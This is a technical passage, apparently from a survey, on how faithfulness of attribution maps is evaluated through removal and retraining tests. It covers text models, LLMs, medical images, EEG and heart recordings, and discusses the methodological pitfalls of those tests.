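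For example, two copies of the model might both give "superb" a score of 0.95, while the first gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The measured importance of "superb" would be 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both had learned the same thing about the word. Someone who takes measured importance to reflect what the model learned would be misled.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by applying each to random tokens and measuring how well BERT and RoBERTa still classified the texts. The two best methods were replacing the tokens with the mask token and making the network's attention ignore them. Averaging the predictions over replacement words proposed by a language model often gave an accuracy more than 10 percentage points below that of the best method. With photographs, by contrast, infilling with a diffusion model kept the original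 class most recognisable. One possible reason is that a natural-sounding replacement word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "terrible" replaces "superb".

### Training the model to accept masked words

Hase and colleagues then added to the training data a second copy of each text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the replacements they tried.

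Masked training changed which explanation methods scored best. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the ordinary model's sufficiency (lower is better) was 11.9 points for Anchors, which searches for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, and 20.0 for LIME. With masked training, Anchors scored 31.0 and LIME 27.1, so LIME was better. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1.

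They also used an unusually demanding control, which tried many random sets of words and kept the one with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons with the same computing budget. The control searched directly for a good score, so this result doesn't show that LIME did worse than chance.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this kind of training and tested it with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. They masked between 0% and 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch and left the other half unmasked. Performance on unmasked texts did not fall.

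They checked in two ways whether the model could handle masked texts. First, they masked every token, which leaves only the length of the text. A model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The model with masked training reached this level, but the ordinary model did not. Second, they compared the model's internal activations on the test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only masked training consistently avoided a detectable distribution shift, although such a check cannot rule one out.

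Their removal test masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the map, masks the next 10%, and so on. The model stays the same throughout, whereas Recursive ROAR retrains it before recomputing each map. The table shows the area between each method's performance curve and that of random masking, in percentage points, where higher is better.

| Method | Short film reviews | Questions that combine two sentences |
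|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, with signs | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, by magnitude | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, with signs | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Searching for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

The last two methods use masking themselves, and the search directly optimizes the test's score, so their lead on film reviews is weak evidence that they are more faithful. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this advantage and did about as well on the questions. Methods that use signs to separate evidence for and against an answer can also score higher, because the test then removes only the evidence for the correct answer, which pushes the model towards the wrong one.

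### Keeping the same number of words for every map

Models such as Llama are decoder-only, meaning they write text by repeatedly predicting the next token from those before it. They usually have no mask token, so Madsen and colleagues' method doesn't directly apply to them.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, improve an earlier test that removes tokens at random. Removing a token means setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, to zero. In the earlier test, each token's relevance score, between 0 and 1, was its probability of being kept. A map with higher scores overall therefore kept more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores then did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089. (In this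 test, higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.)

To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average over all m tokens equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose one map gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The order is the same, but the first map would keep 1.3 words on average and the second 2. To keep half the words on average (π = 0.5), the first map needs α = ½. This takes the square root of each score, which gives the second map's scores, so both maps get the same result.

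The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. Let D(keep) be the change when the sampled tokens are the only ones left, D(remove) the change when they are the ones removed, and D(all) the change when every token is removed:

Sufficiency = max(0, D(all) − D(keep)) / D(all)

Comprehensiveness = D(remove) / D(all)

Huang and Chan repeated this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples for each, and used the area under the resulting curve as the score. They tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. Three datasets required a label and two required a generated passage. These are the averages over all five for the largest model:

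| Map | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradients | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. It had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models, but the evidence for it is weaker than this suggests. For each model and dataset, they chose how many of the network's layers it uses by running the same test, while most other methods kept their default settings. On one of the two smaller models, its lead also came entirely from a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets, attention scored 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550.

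On the largest model, random scores did better on comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients. Huang and Chan also found that the methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They don't know whether this is because the models need that much context or because the maps put the most important words in the wrong order. They acknowledge that setting embeddings to zero may still produce unfamiliar inputs.

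### When the output is a passage

A tester can follow the probability of a classifier's one predicted class, but a generated passage contains many predictions. Each token can depend on different words in the prompt, and a single map for the whole passage would obscure these differences. In a biography, for example, the prompt's date of birth may matter when the model writes an age but not when it writes a profession.

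Huang and Chan therefore score every fifth generated token and average the results. They compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If removing some words changes the probabilities of two possible next tokens from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the distance is about 0.32. If removing the entire prompt gives a distance of 0.40, comprehensiveness for that token is 0.32/0.40, or 0.8.

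Text that the model has already written can also distort a removal test. If the prompt calls someone a chemist and the model has repeated the word, removing "chemist" from the prompt may have little effect on the next token, because the word is still in the model's own text. Letting the model write a new passage avoids this, but the two passages may soon differ too much to compare token by token. Madsen and colleagues suggest that a removal test could instead use standard scores for comparing generated text with a reference text, but these scores can miss differences in meaning and penalise harmless changes in wording.

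### Small lesions and neighbouring pixels

Many pixels in medical images are similar to their neighbours, so removing a few destroys little information. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, deal with this by dividing each image into segments of similar colour. They rank the segments by average relevance, replace them one at a time with the mean colour of the dataset, and measure how quickly the class score falls.

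To see whether this made the test more sensitive, they compared gradient maps with random choices on 40 ordinary photographs. Replacing segments with the mean colour separated the two clearly (p = 0.000004), while replacing the same number of individual pixels barely did (p = 0.04). Replacing segments with black did not separate them significantly (p = 0.12), so the replacement value still mattered.

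They then tested a network that classified close-up photographs of skin into seven diseases. Higher scores are better.

| Map | Score |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 35.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 33.0 |
| Edge detector | 30.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29.2 |
| Gradients | 25.7 |
| LIME | 23.2 |
| Random | 19.2 |

All six attribution methods beat a random ranking, but an edge detector beat three of them. Beating a random ranking therefore doesn't show that a method is better than a simple image filter. The edge detector may have done well because a skin lesion is often the most conspicuous thing in the image, so its outline is a good guess at where the evidence lies. Rieger and Hansen caution that they trained the network on a small dataset.

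Removal tests are harder on high-resolution scans because a lesion can be a very small part of the image. A 30-by-30-pixel lesion covers 0.02% of a 2,048-by-2,048 scan. If the tester removes 1% of the pixels at each step, the first step removes an area over 40 times the size of the lesion. A map that ranks the lesion first gets the same score as one that ranks it just inside the top 1%, so the early steps need to be much smaller. Shrinking the scan to 224 by 224 pixels would leave the lesion only about three pixels wide.

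Averaging scores over segments can also hide a small lesion. Suppose a map gives those 900 pixels a score of 1, but they belong to a segment of 10,000 pixels whose other scores are all 0. The segment's average is 0.09, so the tester would first remove a segment of healthy tissue that scores 0.1 throughout, even though the lesion's pixels have much higher scores.

Retraining tests on such images also take a lot of computing time. Rieger and Hansen estimated that, even for ordinary photographs, running ROAR on all the methods they considered would take 241 days on eight graphics processors.

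### Brain recordings and autism

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues recorded EEGs from 88 young people, 40 of them autistic, while each looked at 48 faces. For each participant, they trained networks to tell from the EEG whether the face was happy, sad, angry or afraid. Each recording had 30 channels and 752 time points, or 22,560 features.

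The networks were right 86.0% of the time for the non-autistic participants and 93.4% for the autistic ones. The non-autistic participants named the emotion correctly 81.5% of the time, and the autistic participants did so 77.6% of the time.

Mayor-Torres and colleagues tested which attribution methods were reliable with ROAR, which removes the highlighted features and trains new networks. They first averaged the maps within each group and over the four emotions, so everyone in a group had the same features removed. This prevents mask leakage, because a mask that is the same for every emotion cannot reveal which emotion the person saw. But an average can misrepresent individuals. If half the networks in a group rely on early brain activity and half on late activity, the average map highlights both, although no network uses both.

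One control removed features at random. Others removed slices of 47 consecutive time points from one channel, either at random or in the order of the map's scores. SmoothGrad differed significantly from the random control at removal settings of 0.7 and 0.9, while SmoothGrad-Squared and layer-wise relevance propagation differed from it at 0.2. In several comparisons, removing ranked slices lowered accuracy more than removing single points ranked by the same method. As with pixels, a network can probably fill in scattered gaps more easily than a continuous one.

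These results do not establish which method is best. The paper calls its settings removal rates, but its formula uses them as cut-offs on the relevance scores, so it is unclear how many features each setting removed. Its discussion recommends SmoothGrad-Squared, partly because it is easy to implement, but its conclusion names three other methods as more reliable.

### Holding out whole participants

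Recordings from the same person share features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the effects of skull shape and electrode position. Suppose a tester trains a network to diagnose autism on 47 recordings from each person and tests it on the remaining one. The network could learn to recognise each person and memorise their diagnosis. Its accuracy might be close to 100% even if it would fail on anyone new. A retraining test would then favour maps that highlight the features that identify individuals. Holding out whole participants prevents this, because the network is tested only on people whose recordings were not in its training data.

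Mayor-Torres and colleagues trained on 47 of a person's recordings, tested on the other one, and repeated this for all 48, so they did not hold out whole participants. This is less of a problem for recognising emotions, because everyone saw 12 faces for each emotion, so knowing who the person is doesn't reveal the answer. The accuracies are reasonable estimates for new recordings of the same people, but they don't show how well a network would work for someone new.

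A separate problem is that every recording contributed to its group's average map, so the recordings used to test the retrained networks had also influenced which features were removed. The researchers could have computed the average map from 30 of the autistic participants and run the retraining test on the other 10. Each person could still have had a personal network, and the result would have shown whether the map applied to new people.

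### Heart recordings and other time series

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, ran removal tests without retraining the networks. They trained the networks on recordings with up to 80% of the time points replaced by random noise, then replaced points in the same way during the tests. They used three datasets, including heart recordings in which the networks had to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction.

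The table shows results for the heart recordings, based on how much the class score falls when the most relevant points are removed first. Higher values are better. The first, second and fourth methods all estimate Shapley values.

| Map | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
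| Integrated Gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Shapley value sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, but it did about as well as chance on the heart recordings. It may have used too few samples for so many time points, in which case the problem lies in the estimate rather than in Shapley values.

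Turbé and colleagues also checked whether each time point's relevance score matched the size of its effect on the prediction. For all six methods they tested, the scores were more useful for ranking time points than for predicting how much each contributed. A time point with a tenth of the total relevance did not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction.

The Shapley map in the example highlighted a compact part of the heartbeat that cardiologists also examine. It also suggested that the network relied almost entirely on one of the recorded signals, although doctors use others too. That reliance could be a weakness if the signal were noisy or missing.

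An average fall in score can hide large differences between recordings. If the average fall is 0.5, every score may have fallen by 0.5, or half may have fallen by 1 and the rest not at all. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore proposes examining the distribution of the falls as well as their average.

### Features, replacements and held-out data

The table compares the main choices in these studies.

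| Study | Feature | Replacement | Data used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Word or piece of a word | None (deleted) | Texts from separate documents, except in one dataset |
| Madsen and colleagues | Word or piece of a word | Mask token | Separate test texts |
| Huang and Chan | Word or piece of a word | Embedding of zeros | Samples from public datasets |
| Rieger and Hansen | Image segment | Mean colour | Separate test images for ordinary photographs |
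| Mayor-Torres and colleagues | One channel at one time point, or a slice | Zero | One recording at a time from a familiar person |
| Turbé and colleagues | One signal at one time point | Random noise | A separate evaluation set |

The same replacement for removed values can have different effects on different kinds of data. For example, zero is an ordinary value in an EEG that fluctuates around zero, but no ordinary word has an embedding of all zeros.

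It can be hard to know whether test data are held out from a large language model, because developers train these models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the film reviews that a tester later uses. Newly written reviews would be safer. Similarly, tests on medical scans and brain recordings should use data from new people, preferably at another hospital if the model will be used there.
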